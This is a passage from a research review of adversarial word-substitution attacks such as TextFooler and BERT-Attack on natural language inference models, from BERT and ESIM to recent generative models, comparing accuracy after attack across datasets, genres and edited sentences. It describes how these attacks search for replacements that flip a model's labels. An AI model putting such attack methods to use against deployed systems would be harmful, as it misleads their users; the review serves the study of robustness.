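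When a model had labelled the original pair correctly, it also labelled 97% of the variants correctly. But Zgreabăn and colleagues found that most models matched their original accuracy only if the score required no more than about half of a pair's variants to be correct. This was true of fine-tuned models such as BERT and of two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9b. Any imperfect model scores lower under a stricter criterion, but these errors cannot come from not knowing how the original word relates to its replacement.

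### What pretraining repaired

Pretraining gave BERT much of the word knowledge that earlier models lacked. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) reported accuracies on Breaking NLI of 92.2% for BERT-base and 94.2% for BERT-large. They fine-tuned both on MultiNLI, whereas the ESIM in the table above was trained on SNLI. But Li and Sethy's BERT, also trained on SNLI, scored 91.1%, so different training data cannot explain the gap of about 25 points between BERT and ESIM. BERT-large has twice as many layers as BERT-base but scored only two points higher, so Chien and Kalita concluded that word meaning is fairly basic for such a network to learn.

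These totals are only a few points above the 87.4% a model would score by always answering "contradiction". Better evidence comes from MoNLI, a test of 2,678 pairs that Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. They replaced one noun in an SNLI sentence with a more general or more specific one, and used each pair in both directions. "Flowers" entails "plants" but not the reverse, so half of the pairs are entailments and half are neutral. Because the two sentences share the same words in either direction, a model can't use word overlap to tell which direction is the entailment.

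In some of the sentences, the word "not" reverses the relation, so that "not holding plants" entails "not holding flowers".

| Model trained on SNLI | Without "not" | With "not" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESIM | 86.6% | 39.4% |
| BERT | 94.4% | 2.2% |

BERT had clearly learned which nouns were more general, and ESIM had learned most of them. But BERT got almost every negated pair wrong, because it applied the relation between the nouns as if "not" were absent. Only 38 SNLI examples have a negation in both sentences, so it had little opportunity to learn how negation changes that relation. After further training on negated pairs, BERT scored 90.0% on new ones with different nouns and kept its accuracy on SNLI. Without pretraining, the same network reached only 62.3%. Geiger and colleagues concluded that pretraining had supplied the knowledge of words, but the NLI data had failed to teach the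 models how negation changes the relations between them.

The attack results limit how much missing word knowledge can explain. BERT scores 91% on Breaking NLI, about 25 points above InferSent, but TextFooler reduced both models to about 4% accuracy on SNLI. Missing knowledge could still be the cause, because TextFooler can try dozens of variants and needs only one error, and 91% accuracy is far too low to withstand that. But then models would need almost perfect knowledge of words to be robust, and better dictionaries would bring only slow progress.

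### Word knowledge in newer language models

BERT-large matches the estimated human level on Breaking NLI, so that test has little left to measure. Later tests, such as *SherLIiC* (Schmitt and Schütze, 2019), are harder. It contains 3,985 possible inferences between relations, chosen so that words' tendency to occur in similar contexts would help little, and it was difficult for the NLI models of the time.

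Newer language models still use cues that stand in for word meaning. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, noticed that when a premise entails a hypothesis, the hypothesis tends to have the more common verb. General verbs such as "talk" are usually more common than specific ones such as "whisper", so frequency is a reasonable guide to entailment. The researchers split a test set into pairs that fit this pattern and pairs that go against it. Llama-3-70B had an area under the curve of 84.3 on the first group and 70.6 on the second, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Fine-tuning on inference data widened the gap in all four models tested, from 12 points to 23 in Llama-3-8B.

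Synonyms remain a weak point for language models by at least one measure. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) examined how three models represent related words. It found fairly clear geometric patterns for hypernyms and hyponyms but none for synonyms, and all three models did worse on antonyms than older, fixed word vectors. This is only indirect evidence about how a model would label a sentence pair, because a model may be able to use a relation that leaves no simple geometric pattern.

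Like KIM, the method in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez, 2026) gives models information about how words are related. It retrieves word relations from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, and puts them in the prompts of large language models. It sorts the relations into those that support an entailment, such as "man" to "person", and those that count against it, such as "person" to "man" or "running" to "walking". Accuracy rose by about 10% for some models, mainly on pairs that are not entailments.

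## Whether BERT resists attacks better than ESIM and InferSent

BERT usually makes fewer mistakes than ESIM and InferSent on fixed sets of altered sentences. On Breaking NLI, for example, it scores about 25 points higher. But when an attack searches for each model's weak points, BERT does little or no better than the older models.

### TextFooler against the three models

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 pairs from each evaluation set. In the table below, "survived" is the percentage of pairs on which the attack failed, out of those the model classified correctly before the attack.

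| Dataset | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Survived | Words changed | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | InferSent | 84.3% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 18.0% | 57 |
| SNLI | ESIM | 86.5% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 18.1% | 58 |
| SNLI | BERT | 89.4% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI, matched | InferSent | 70.9% | 6.7% | 9.4% | 13.8% | 70 |
| MultiNLI, matched | ESIM | 77.6% | 7.7% | 9.9% | 14.5% | 72 |
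| MultiNLI, matched | BERT | 85.1% | 9.6% | 11.3% | 15.2% | 78 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | InferSent | 69.6% | 6.9% | 9.9% | 14.6% | 83 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | ESIM | 75.8% | 7.3% | 9.6% | 14.6% | 87 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | BERT | 82.1% | 8.3% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 86 |

Under attack on SNLI, BERT kept 4.0% accuracy, slightly less than ESIM's 5.1%. BERT kept the highest accuracy on both MultiNLI sets, but by at most three percentage points. The attack also needed nearly the same effort against each model. On SNLI, it changed between 18.0% and 18.5% of the words, a difference of 0.04 words in an eight-word hypothesis.

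Most of these gaps are within sampling error. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* pairs, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for 1,000 pairs is 0.7 points at 5% accuracy and 0.9 points at 10%. The 95% margin on the difference between two models is larger, because both scores are uncertain:

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy after the attack | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESIM over BERT, SNLI | 1.1 points | ± 1.8 |
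| BERT over ESIM, MultiNLI matched | 1.9 points | ± 2.5 |
| BERT over ESIM, MultiNLI mismatched | 1.0 points | ± 2.4 |
| BERT over InferSent, MultiNLI matched | 2.9 points | ± 2.4 |

Only BERT's lead over InferSent on matched pairs exceeds its margin, and that lead comes partly from BERT's higher starting accuracy. In terms of pairs that survived, it shrinks to 1.8 points, with a margin of 3.0. (These margins treat the models as if each had its own random sample. If all three faced the same 1,000 pairs, as seems likely, the true margins are probably a little smaller.)

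Jin and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are generally harder to attack. Their results on tasks other than NLI support this. On long film reviews, TextFooler reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 89.2% to 0.0% but left BERT's at 13.6%. On news topics, it left the convolutional network at 1.5% and BERT at 12.5%. Pretraining therefore protected BERT in classification, but it is unclear why it helped so little in NLI.

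This may be partly because attacks on NLI more often change the correct label. Better understanding does not help a model on such pairs and could even lower its score.

The scores are also so low that they can hide real differences. Suppose one model has an 85% chance of labeling each variant correctly and another has a 90% chance, independently for each variant, and the attack tries 60 variants of each pair. The chance of labeling all 60 correctly is then 0.006% for the first model and 0.2% for the second, so the two look about equally weak. The few pairs that survive the attack may simply have few possible variants, for example because the hypothesis has only two replaceable words. A weaker attack would separate the models better. Jin and colleagues' version with randomly chosen words might have done so, but they ran it only on BERT.

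### Whether reading the sentences separately protects ESIM

By contrast, Li and colleagues described ESIM as more robust than BERT after running BERT-Attack on MultiNLI. They suggested that ESIM benefits from encoding the two sentences separately.

| Model | Sentence edited | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Survived | Words changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESIM | Not stated | 76.2% | 9.6% | 12.6% | 21.7% |
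| BERT-large | Not stated | 86.4% | 13.2% | 15.3% | 7.4% |
| BERT-base (matched) | Hypothesis | 85.1% | 7.9% | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| BERT-base (matched) | Premise | 85.1% | 11.9% | 14.0% | 7.9% |

BERT-large kept the higher accuracy, so their case for ESIM must rest on the last column, which shows that the attack had to change about three times as large a share of the words to fool ESIM as to fool BERT-large. If this difference holds up, it is an advantage, because replacing a fifth of a sentence's words is easier for a reader to notice and more likely to change the sentence's meaning.

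Separate encoding does not explain ESIM's result well, however. ESIM encodes the sentences separately only at first, before it aligns their words. InferSent keeps them separate until the end, so it should be the hardest to attack if separate encoding is protective, but it did no better than the others under TextFooler. A protective feature of ESIM's design should also have helped under both attacks, but ESIM's advantage in words changed disappears under TextFooler, which changed 14.5% of the words on matched pairs to attack ESIM and 15.2% to attack BERT.

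The difference may instead come from how BERT-Attack chooses replacements. It took them all from BERT-base, whichever model it was attacking. A BERT classifier has the same vocabulary of word pieces as BERT-base, whereas ESIM has its own list of whole words, which may not include some of the replacements. It is hard to know whether this makes ESIM easier or harder to fool.

BERT-Attack's ranking of words by masking may also be less reliable for ESIM, which wasn't trained with the mask symbol. A poor ranking wastes changes on unimportant words. When Li and colleagues attacked BERT by replacing words in random order, the share of changed words rose from 8.8% to 12.2%. But BERT's accuracy after the attack also rose, from 7.9% to 20.2%, while ESIM's was only 9.6%, so a poor ranking is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

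The comparison also depends on which sentence the attack edited, which Li and colleagues do not report for ESIM or BERT-large. The results for BERT-large look more like those for edited premises, because changing one word in an average 11-word hypothesis already changes 9.1% of the words, more than the 7.4% they report. If they edited the premises, ESIM's 9.6% should be compared with BERT-base's 11.9%, and ESIM scored lower than either BERT model. If they edited the hypotheses, ESIM did slightly better than BERT-base, at 9.6% against 7.9%.

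### Examples that fool more than one model

An adversarial example made for one model can be tested on another to see whether it fools that model too, which is called transfer. Jin and colleagues tested this on SNLI with TextFooler examples that had succeeded against the first model, and Li and colleagues did the same on MultiNLI with BERT-Attack examples. Lower accuracy on the second model means more of the examples transferred.

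| Dataset | Examples made against | Accuracy of InferSent | Accuracy of ESIM | Accuracy of BERT-base | Accuracy of BERT-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | InferSent | – | 62.7% | 67.7% | – |
| SNLI | ESIM | 49.4% | – | 59.3% | – |
| SNLI | BERT-base | 58.2% | 54.6% | – | – |
| MultiNLI | ESIM | – | – | 60% | 59% |
| MultiNLI | BERT-base | – | 59% | – | 43% |
| MultiNLI | BERT-large | – | 60% | 45% | – |

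On SNLI, BERT does best on adversarial examples made against other models. It beats ESIM by 5.0 points on examples made against InferSent, and InferSent by 9.9 points on those made against ESIM. Some of this lead reflects ordinary accuracy, since BERT also scores 3 to 5 points higher on unaltered pairs. Still, the result agrees with Breaking NLI that BERT is better on altered sentences that were not chosen for their effect on it. Most of that advantage disappears when an attack can test dozens of variants on BERT itself.

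The same results show that the models share many weaknesses. Between 32% and 51% of the SNLI examples made to attack one model also fooled another, far more than the 11% to 16% of unaltered pairs that these models get wrong. Only 10% to 25% of the film-review examples fooled a second model.

Jin and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that examples made against BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best. InferSent scored 58.2% on the examples made against BERT and 49.4% on those made against ESIM, so the ESIM examples fooled it more often. This may be because InferSent is more similar to ESIM than to BERT. InferSent and ESIM both use ready-made word vectors and LSTMs, and neither has BERT's pretraining.

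On MultiNLI, the similarity between the two BERT models is much clearer. Examples made against BERT-base cut BERT-large's accuracy from 86% to 43%, but ESIM's only from 76% to 59%. BERT-large has twice as many layers as BERT-base, but both were pretrained on the same text with the same tasks, and the extra layers evidently did not remove their shared weaknesses. ESIM therefore beats BERT-large by 16 points on these examples, although it is less accurate on ordinary pairs. Ranking models on examples made against a relative of one of them can therefore mislead.

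Some examples may transfer because the word replacement changed the correct label, rather than because the models share mistakes. Neither group had people check the labels of the transferred examples.

### Later encoders on AdvGLUE

Wang and colleagues tested BERT-large and five newer pretrained models on the human-checked MultiNLI pairs in their AdvGLUE benchmark. The newer models were RoBERTa, which is BERT trained longer on more text; ALBERT, which reuses one set of weights in every layer; DeBERTa, which represents a word's content and position separately; ELECTRA, which was pretrained to spot replaced words; and T5, which writes its answer as text. The last two columns give accuracy on the examples from two particular attacks, averaged over all five AdvGLUE tasks, not just MultiNLI.

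| Model | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched | TextFooler examples, five tasks | BERT-Attack examples, five tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 28.7% | 27.1% | 42.0% | 45.2% |
| ELECTRA-large | 14.6% | 20.2% | 43.1% | 48.0% |
| T5-large | 48.4% | 39.0% | 60.0% | 64.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 50.8% | 39.6% | 56.5% | 60.5% |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 51.8% | 44.2% | 66.7% | 73.5% |
| DeBERTa-large | 58.4% | 52.5% | 65.1% | 68.0% |

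DeBERTa's score on matched pairs is twice BERT's, so the newer designs seem to have brought real progress, but it is still far below human performance. A randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority label on 89% of the MultiNLI pairs that survived the filters. ELECTRA had the highest average of the six models on the ordinary GLUE tasks, yet it did worse than random guessing on these pairs, even though its pretraining involved detecting replaced words.

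The ranking favours DeBERTa and T5 over BERT and RoBERTa, because Wang and colleagues kept only examples that fooled all of their target models, which were versions of BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa and BERT share this disadvantage, so RoBERTa's large lead over BERT is the most trustworthy comparison in the table.

The MultiNLI scores also measure much more than word substitution. Of the 1,864 test pairs, 874 come from word-level attacks, and 402 of those use misspellings. Only 344 pairs (18% of the total) come from attacks that replace whole words: TextFooler, BERT-Attack and SememePSO, which draws its replacements from a database of word meanings. The other test pairs include paraphrases, irrelevant additions such as "and true is true", and difficult pairs written by people.

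Wang and colleagues' attack statistics give a more direct, if rough, indication of how well RoBERTa resists attacks. On MultiNLI, TextFooler succeeded on 61.5% of the pairs that the target models had labelled correctly, averaged over one BERT target and two RoBERTa-based ones. In Jin and colleagues' test on matched pairs, its success rate against BERT alone was 88.7%. If BERT was equally vulnerable in Wang and colleagues' test, TextFooler fooled the two RoBERTa-based targets only about 48% of the time on average. The same calculation for BERT-Attack gives about 52%. These estimates assume that both groups ran the attacks with the same settings, which may not be true. If they are roughly right, RoBERTa is considerably harder to attack than BERT, and the similar scores of InferSent, ESIM and BERT do not mean that all neural models are equally fragile.

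### Generative language models

No study appears to have run TextFooler or a similar search directly against a current generative model on SNLI or MultiNLI. The closest evidence comes from fixed sets of adversarial examples made for older models, which are a much easier test because they weren't chosen to fool the model being tested.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 121 language models on safety, security and privacy. Its tests include the MultiNLI parts of AdvGLUE and its larger successor, AdvGLUE++. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) describes AdvGLUE++ as a set of examples generated by attacks such as TextFooler, SememePSO and TextBugger, which introduces misspellings.

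| Model | AdvGLUE, MultiNLI | AdvGLUE++, MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.8% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.3% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.4% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 73.6% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 71.9% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.0% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.2% | 35.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.7% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 51.2% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 50.4% | 35.8% |

The best of these models do very well on AdvGLUE. Gemini 3 Flash scores close to the 89% agreement among people. Like several others in the table, it is a small, fast member of its family. But scores vary widely, and GPT-4o scores no higher than RoBERTa-large did in 2021. The AdvGLUE scores are all multiples of 1/121, which implies a test of only 121 pairs. A score of 60% then has a margin of about 9 points, so the order of the models in the middle of the table is uncertain. Wang and colleagues also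 tested the encoders on a different, larger set, since they keep 90% of AdvGLUE hidden and run submitted models on it themselves.

Larger models aren't reliably more robust. The Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did as well on AdvGLUE++ as the one with 122 billion, though it was 21 points behind on AdvGLUE. Llama 3.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss 120B, three of the 121 models in the study, all scored below 33% on AdvGLUE++, which is worse than guessing among three equally common labels. A capable model can score this low if the examples exploit a weakness it shares with the models originally attacked, or if many of the labels are wrong.

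Deniz and colleagues report no scores on unaltered MultiNLI pairs, so their results do not show how many errors the attacks caused. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* gives 81.5% for GPT-4o on unaltered matched pairs, after correcting for the model's preference for certain answers. GPT-4o scored about 31 points lower than that on AdvGLUE and 46 points lower on AdvGLUE++, though the two studies worded their prompts differently.

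Some recent models do surprisingly badly even without an attack. In the same study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 74.2% on MultiNLI and Grok 4.7 scored 71.8%, both below the 76.9% that ESIM reached in Jin and colleagues' standard test. ESIM's higher score hardly shows that it understands more, because it had trained on hundreds of thousands of MultiNLI labels and could learn the annotators' habits, while the language models had only an instruction. All eight language models in the study scored at least 98% on 168 new MultiNLI-style pairs whose intended labels human readers had confirmed. Many of their errors on MultiNLI are therefore probably disagreements over where to draw the line between labels, and some of their errors on AdvGLUE may be too.

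A low score can also have causes unrelated to word meaning. In tests by Deniz and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9 for adversarial robustness, averaged over AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, but a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6. They attribute the drop to a loss of robustness from the training method. But guessing would score at least 33% on each of these tasks, and this version scored only 10.0% on reworded film reviews with two possible labels. More likely, most of its responses did not contain a usable answer.

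*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) altered sentence pairs from XNLI, a set of MultiNLI-style pairs translated into many languages, to test two generative models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 3B. BERT models replaced words in the pairs without using the tested models' responses, so the test measures average accuracy rather than worst-case accuracy. The paper reports that Gemini was vulnerable in every language tested and tended to fall back on "neutral", which it interprets as a safe choice under uncertainty. But neutral may often have been the correct answer. If BERT replaces "guitar" with "piano" in the hypothesis of an entailment, the premise may no longer settle whether the hypothesis is true.

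## Whether genre, length and the edited sentence matter

SNLI hypotheses are short sentences about photographs, while MultiNLI hypotheses are longer and cover a wider range of subjects. Whether BERT is easier to fool on one dataset than on the other depends on the attack. Because the datasets differ in genre, sentence length and vocabulary, a gap in robustness between them wouldn't by itself show which of these caused it.

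### SNLI against MultiNLI

The table gives BERT's accuracy after attacks on the hypothesis. The margins assume 1,000 pairs per dataset, except for RL-ATTACK, where they use the standard errors Chen and colleagues published.

| Attack | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | Difference | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic attack | 14.7% | 21.8% | +7.1 points | ± 3.4 |
| TextFooler | 4.0% | 9.6% | +5.6 points | ± 2.2 |
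| HQA-Attack | 1.3% | 2.9% | +1.6 points | ± 1.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 7.4% | 7.9% | +0.5 points | ± 2.3 |
| Hard-label genetic attack | 5.2% | 5.2% | 0.0 points | ± 1.9 |
| RL-ATTACK | 2.0% | 0.9% | −1.1 points | ± 1.2 |

BERT was clearly more robust on MultiNLI under the genetic attack and TextFooler, even though its accuracy there was about four points lower before the attacks. Under the other attacks, the difference was small or absent. The source of the replacement words doesn't explain this pattern, because the hard-label genetic attack uses the same counter-fitted embeddings as TextFooler.

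TextFooler fooled BERT more often on SNLI than on MultiNLI in its original test, but not in a rerun. Jin and colleagues fooled BERT on 95.5% of the SNLI pairs it had labelled correctly and 88.7% of the matched MultiNLI pairs. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler on their own BERT models, it succeeded on 94.5% for SNLI and 95.1% for MultiNLI.

### What length changes

Attacks on MultiNLI change a smaller share of the words, but this is mostly because the hypotheses are longer. Multiplying the share by the average length gives a rough count of changed words:

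| Attack | SNLI (8 words) | MultiNLI, matched (11 words) | MultiNLI, mismatched (12 words) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic attack | 20.8%, or 1.7 words | 18.2%, or 2.0 words | 19.0%, or 2.3 words |
| TextFooler | 18.5%, or 1.5 words | 15.2%, or 1.7 words | 14.6%, or 1.8 words |
| BERT-Attack | 12.4%, or 1.0 words | 8.8%, or 1.0 words | 8.0%, or 1.0 words |

BERT-Attack changes about one word in all three sets. TextFooler changes fewer than two, and slightly more on MultiNLI than on SNLI.

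A longer hypothesis gives an attacker more possible substitutions. If it has *k* replaceable words with *m* candidates each, there are *km* ways to change one word and *m*²*k*(*k* − 1)/2 ways to change two. With ten candidates per word, going from four replaceable words to six raises the number of one-word changes from 40 to 60 and the number of two-word changes from 600 to 1,500. TextFooler's query counts grow in proportion to length, at about seven queries per word in all three sets. For these reasons, MultiNLI should be the easier dataset to attack. But each word is a smaller part of a longer sentence, so replacing it may affect the model's prediction less.

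Film reviews allow a better test of length, because Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on two sentiment datasets, one with single sentences averaging 20 words and the other with whole reviews averaging 215. TextFooler succeeded on 86.6% of the sentences and 85.0% of the reviews, so a tenfold difference in length hardly affected the success rate, although the attack had to change about 13 words per review and three per sentence. These results apply only partly to NLI, because a long review usually expresses its opinion several times, whereas a single word can decide the label of a hypothesis.

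Length also affects the similarity scores meant to show whether an attack preserved the meaning. TextFooler's average score against BERT is 0.45 on SNLI and 0.57 on matched MultiNLI. Jin and colleagues found that the share of changed words accounts for nearly all the variation in the NLI scores (r² = 0.97), and calculating r² from the nine averages they published, for three models on three evaluation sets, gives the same value. So the higher score on MultiNLI largely reflects the replacement of one or two words in a longer sentence, rather than gentler changes.

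The similarity check may skip some short sentences. TextAttack, a software library that reimplements published attacks, has a version of TextFooler that compares only a 15-word window around each changed word. For texts under 15 words, it skips the comparison and records a perfect score. If the original program applies the same rule to the hypothesis alone, most hypotheses in both datasets go unchecked, though fewer in MultiNLI than in SNLI. That would fit the results of removing the check, which lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.4 points on SNLI and 1.7 points on matched MultiNLI. The rule would explain only about a quarter of TextFooler's 5.6-point gap between the datasets, since 4.3 points remain without the check.

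### Why strict limits reverse the order

Under the strict limits of TFAdjusted, BERT is more robust on SNLI than on MultiNLI. The attack succeeded on 7.2% of SNLI pairs and 14.8% of MultiNLI pairs. This difference is too large to be sampling error if Morris and colleagues attacked about 1,000 pairs from each dataset.

Length probably explains some of this. Very few words have a neighbour close enough to pass the strict limits, so a longer hypothesis is more likely to contain such a word. If every word gives the attack the same small, independent chance of success, a success rate of 7.2% on eight words implies about 10% on 11 words and 11% on 12, which would explain between a third and a half of the gap. The effect looks weaker in film reviews, where TFAdjusted succeeded on 10.6% of the single sentences and 13.9% of the reviews ten times as long.

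The limit on sentence similarity may also have protected SNLI more than MultiNLI, since it is probably harsher on short sentences. When Morris and colleagues removed it, the ratio of the MultiNLI success rate to the SNLI rate fell from 2 to 1.4. This is weak evidence, though, because such ratios tend to shrink as both rates rise.

The remaining difference could come from vocabulary. Captions use many concrete nouns, such as "dog" and "guitar", which have few exact synonyms, while government reports and magazine articles may use more words that can be swapped for others. Nobody seems to have counted the permitted replacements in each dataset, so this is a guess.

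Vocabulary might also explain why TextFooler did so well on SNLI in the original experiment. Its looser limits let it replace a concrete noun with a related but incompatible one, and strict limits would remove such changes. Grammar checks by Morris and colleagues weakly support this. They found errors in 26.7% of TextFooler's SNLI examples and 20.1% of its MultiNLI examples, which suggests that the SNLI replacements fit less well.

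Human judgments can't settle the matter, because each group checked only SNLI or only MultiNLI. Maheshwary and colleagues reported that people gave the original label to 92% of the SNLI examples altered by the hard-label genetic attack. That figure and TextFooler's 85% on SNLI are both higher than BERT-Attack's 70% on MultiNLI, but each comes from a different attack.

### Attacks on the premise

Most published attacks edit only the hypothesis, and later researchers have followed this convention to keep results comparable. For this reason, Chen and colleagues tested RL-ATTACK only on edits to the hypothesis, although they trained it on edits to both sentences. Li and colleagues attacked each sentence separately, and in every case BERT was more robust to edits to the premise than to the hypothesis.

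| Attack | Dataset | Accuracy, hypothesis edited | Accuracy, premise edited | Premise words changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | SNLI | 4.0% | 20.8% | 33.4% |
| TextFooler | MultiNLI, matched | 9.6% | 25.3% | 26.5% |
| TextFooler | MultiNLI, mismatched | 8.3% | 22.9% | 24.7% |
| BERT-Attack | SNLI | 7.4% | 16.1% | 9.3% |
| BERT-Attack | MultiNLI, matched | 7.9% | 11.9% | 7.9% |
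| BERT-Attack | MultiNLI, mismatched | 7.0% | 13.7% | 7.1% |

Li and colleagues report an average premise length of 18 words in SNLI and 21 or 22 in MultiNLI. TextFooler therefore changed five or six words per premise, and BERT-Attack fewer than two. TextFooler changed more partly because it never undoes a replacement, so ineffective changes accumulate. BERT-Attack considers only a fixed share of the most important words. Its suggestions depend on context, and Li and colleagues attacked premises because they expected poor replacements in very short sentences.

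Which dataset is harder depends on the attack. When premises were edited, BERT scored 4.5 points higher on matched MultiNLI than on SNLI under TextFooler, but 4.2 points lower under BERT-Attack. Both differences exceed sampling error.

The similarity scores are even less informative here. TextFooler replaced six words, a third of the total, in SNLI premises and only one or two in hypotheses, yet the premises scored higher (0.54 against 0.45). Replacing six words is unlikely to preserve meaning better than replacing one or two.

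*SemAttack* (2022) supports the finding that premises are harder to attack. It compared several attacks on a BERT model with 82.9% accuracy on SNLI:

| Attack on BERT, SNLI | Success, hypothesis edited | Success, premise edited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 73.2% | 61.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 88.9% | 60.2% |
| SemAttack, all replacement types | 92.6% | 72.7% |
| SemAttack, WordNet synonyms only | 53.8% | 25.4% |

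The two SemAttack rows come from a version that has access to the model's weights and gradients. The last row is the most useful for judging robustness because the attack could use only dictionary synonyms, about two per word on average, though some of these will still belong to the wrong sense of the word. Limiting this attack to the premise cut its success by more than half.

The difference probably arises because premises contain details that are missing from the hypothesis. If the premise is "A child with wet hair is holding a butterfly decorated beach ball" and the hypothesis is "A child is holding a ball", replacing "wet", "hair" or "butterfly" shouldn't affect the label. Most content words in the hypothesis do matter for the label.

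The choice of which sentence to edit also determines which replacements are valid. In strict logic, strengthening the premise preserves entailment but strengthening the hypothesis may not, so replacing "kid" with "girl" is safe only in the premise. For neutral pairs, neither strengthening nor weakening the hypothesis is generally safe, but weakening the premise is. If the weaker premise entailed or contradicted the hypothesis, the original premise would too, because it implies the weaker one.

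However, these guarantees for the premise do not fully hold in NLI, where a hypothesis counts as entailed if the premise makes it very probable. "There is a bird in the garden" makes it very probable that the animal in the garden can fly. Changing "bird" to "penguin" strengthens the premise, but the inference then fails. Added information can overturn a probable conclusion, so people need to check premise edits even when the edits strengthen the premise.

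An attack that measures worst-case accuracy should be free to edit either the premise or the hypothesis. A complete search over both would fool the model on every pair that editing either one alone can break. The usual figures come from attacks that edit only the hypothesis, so in this respect they overstate worst-case accuracy, although they also count many invalid changes as errors.

### Familiar, unfamiliar and individual genres

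Comparing MultiNLI's matched and mismatched sets is a better test of genre than comparing SNLI with MultiNLI, because the average hypothesis length in the two sets differs by only about one word and the same trained model is tested on both. If BERT relied on patterns specific to the genres in its training data, attacks should do more damage on the mismatched set.

There is little sign that BERT withstands attacks better on genres it saw in training. When attacks edit the hypothesis, its accuracy is higher on matched than on mismatched pairs under all six attacks compared above, but only by 0.1 to 1.3 points, always within the margin of error. For example, BERT scored 21.8% on matched pairs and 20.9% on mismatched pairs under the genetic attack, and 2.9% and 1.7% under the attack by Liu and colleagues. The agreement among the attacks is weak evidence of a real difference, since several of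 them used the same 1,000 pairs from each set.

BERT also scored higher on the matched pairs in those samples before any attack, with 85.1% against 82.1% on the mismatched pairs. On the full test sets, Jin and colleagues measured 83.9% and 84.1% respectively, so the matched sample was probably a little easier by chance. When BERT-Attack edited the premises, BERT did slightly better on the mismatched pairs.

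This suggests that unfamiliar genres make little difference on average, but individual genres could still differ a great deal. No published study of word-level attacks appears to report results for individual MultiNLI genres, such as speech, fiction or government documents. The two averages could hide such differences because each combines one kind of conversation with four kinds of writing. If BERT were much weaker on speech than on government prose, both averages could still be the same.

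Splitting the existing results by genre would give only rough estimates. A sample of 1,000 pairs, divided evenly among five genres, has 200 pairs per genre. At an after-attack accuracy of about 10%, the difference between two genres would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

The closest available evidence comes from sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a model. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) sorted such pairs by genre and by the kind of inference they require. RoBERTa-base scored lower on fiction than on Wikipedia text in five of six categories. On pairs tagged as tricky, for example, it scored 0.24 on fiction and 0.36 on Wikipedia. It scored higher on fiction for numerical inferences, at 0.43 against 0.36. Genre may therefore matter for adversarial examples in general, but the writers composed different pairs for each genre, so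 the fiction pairs may have been harder.

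## Whether the failures show shallow reasoning

Researchers often take low after-attack accuracy as evidence that NLI models react to surface cues instead of working out what sentences mean, which is a stronger claim than that the models are fragile. A surface cue is a feature of the wording that tends to occur with a particular label in the training data, as "not" does with contradiction. Jin and colleagues inferred from their attack that BERT depends on a few keywords, and they linked this to an earlier finding that BERT picks up statistical cues from certain words.

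### From a changed answer to a surface cue

The argument runs as follows:

1. The edit leaves the correct label unchanged.
2. A model that reasoned from the meaning of the sentences would keep its answer.
3. The model changes its answer.
4. Therefore, the model relies on surface cues.

The attacks show only that the model changes its answer when words are edited. Many of the edits probably change the correct label too, and even those that preserve it are not enough to show that the model's reasoning is shallow.

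A model that reasons from meaning can still make mistakes, so it may change its answer after a word change that shouldn't affect it. People reason from meaning and still mislabel some unaltered pairs. Even if a model reasons soundly most of the time, an attack that searches long enough can find enough of its occasional errors to reduce its score to a very low level.

Failures under word-level attacks may have causes other than shallow reasoning. A model might not have learned what a particular word means, or a clumsy replacement might produce a sentence unlike anything in its training data. To show that a superficial cue is responsible, researchers have to identify the cue and show that predictions follow it, preferably on a fixed set of sentences.

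### Labels guessed from the hypothesis alone

Annotation artifacts are an obvious source of cues. A classifier that never sees the premise can't judge whether the hypothesis follows from it, so if it does better than always guessing the most common label, it must be using cues in the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues tested this with fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) retrained InferSent's sentence encoder on hypotheses alone.

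| Classifier | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fastText, hypothesis only | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| InferSent's encoder, hypothesis only | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% |
| Always the most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |

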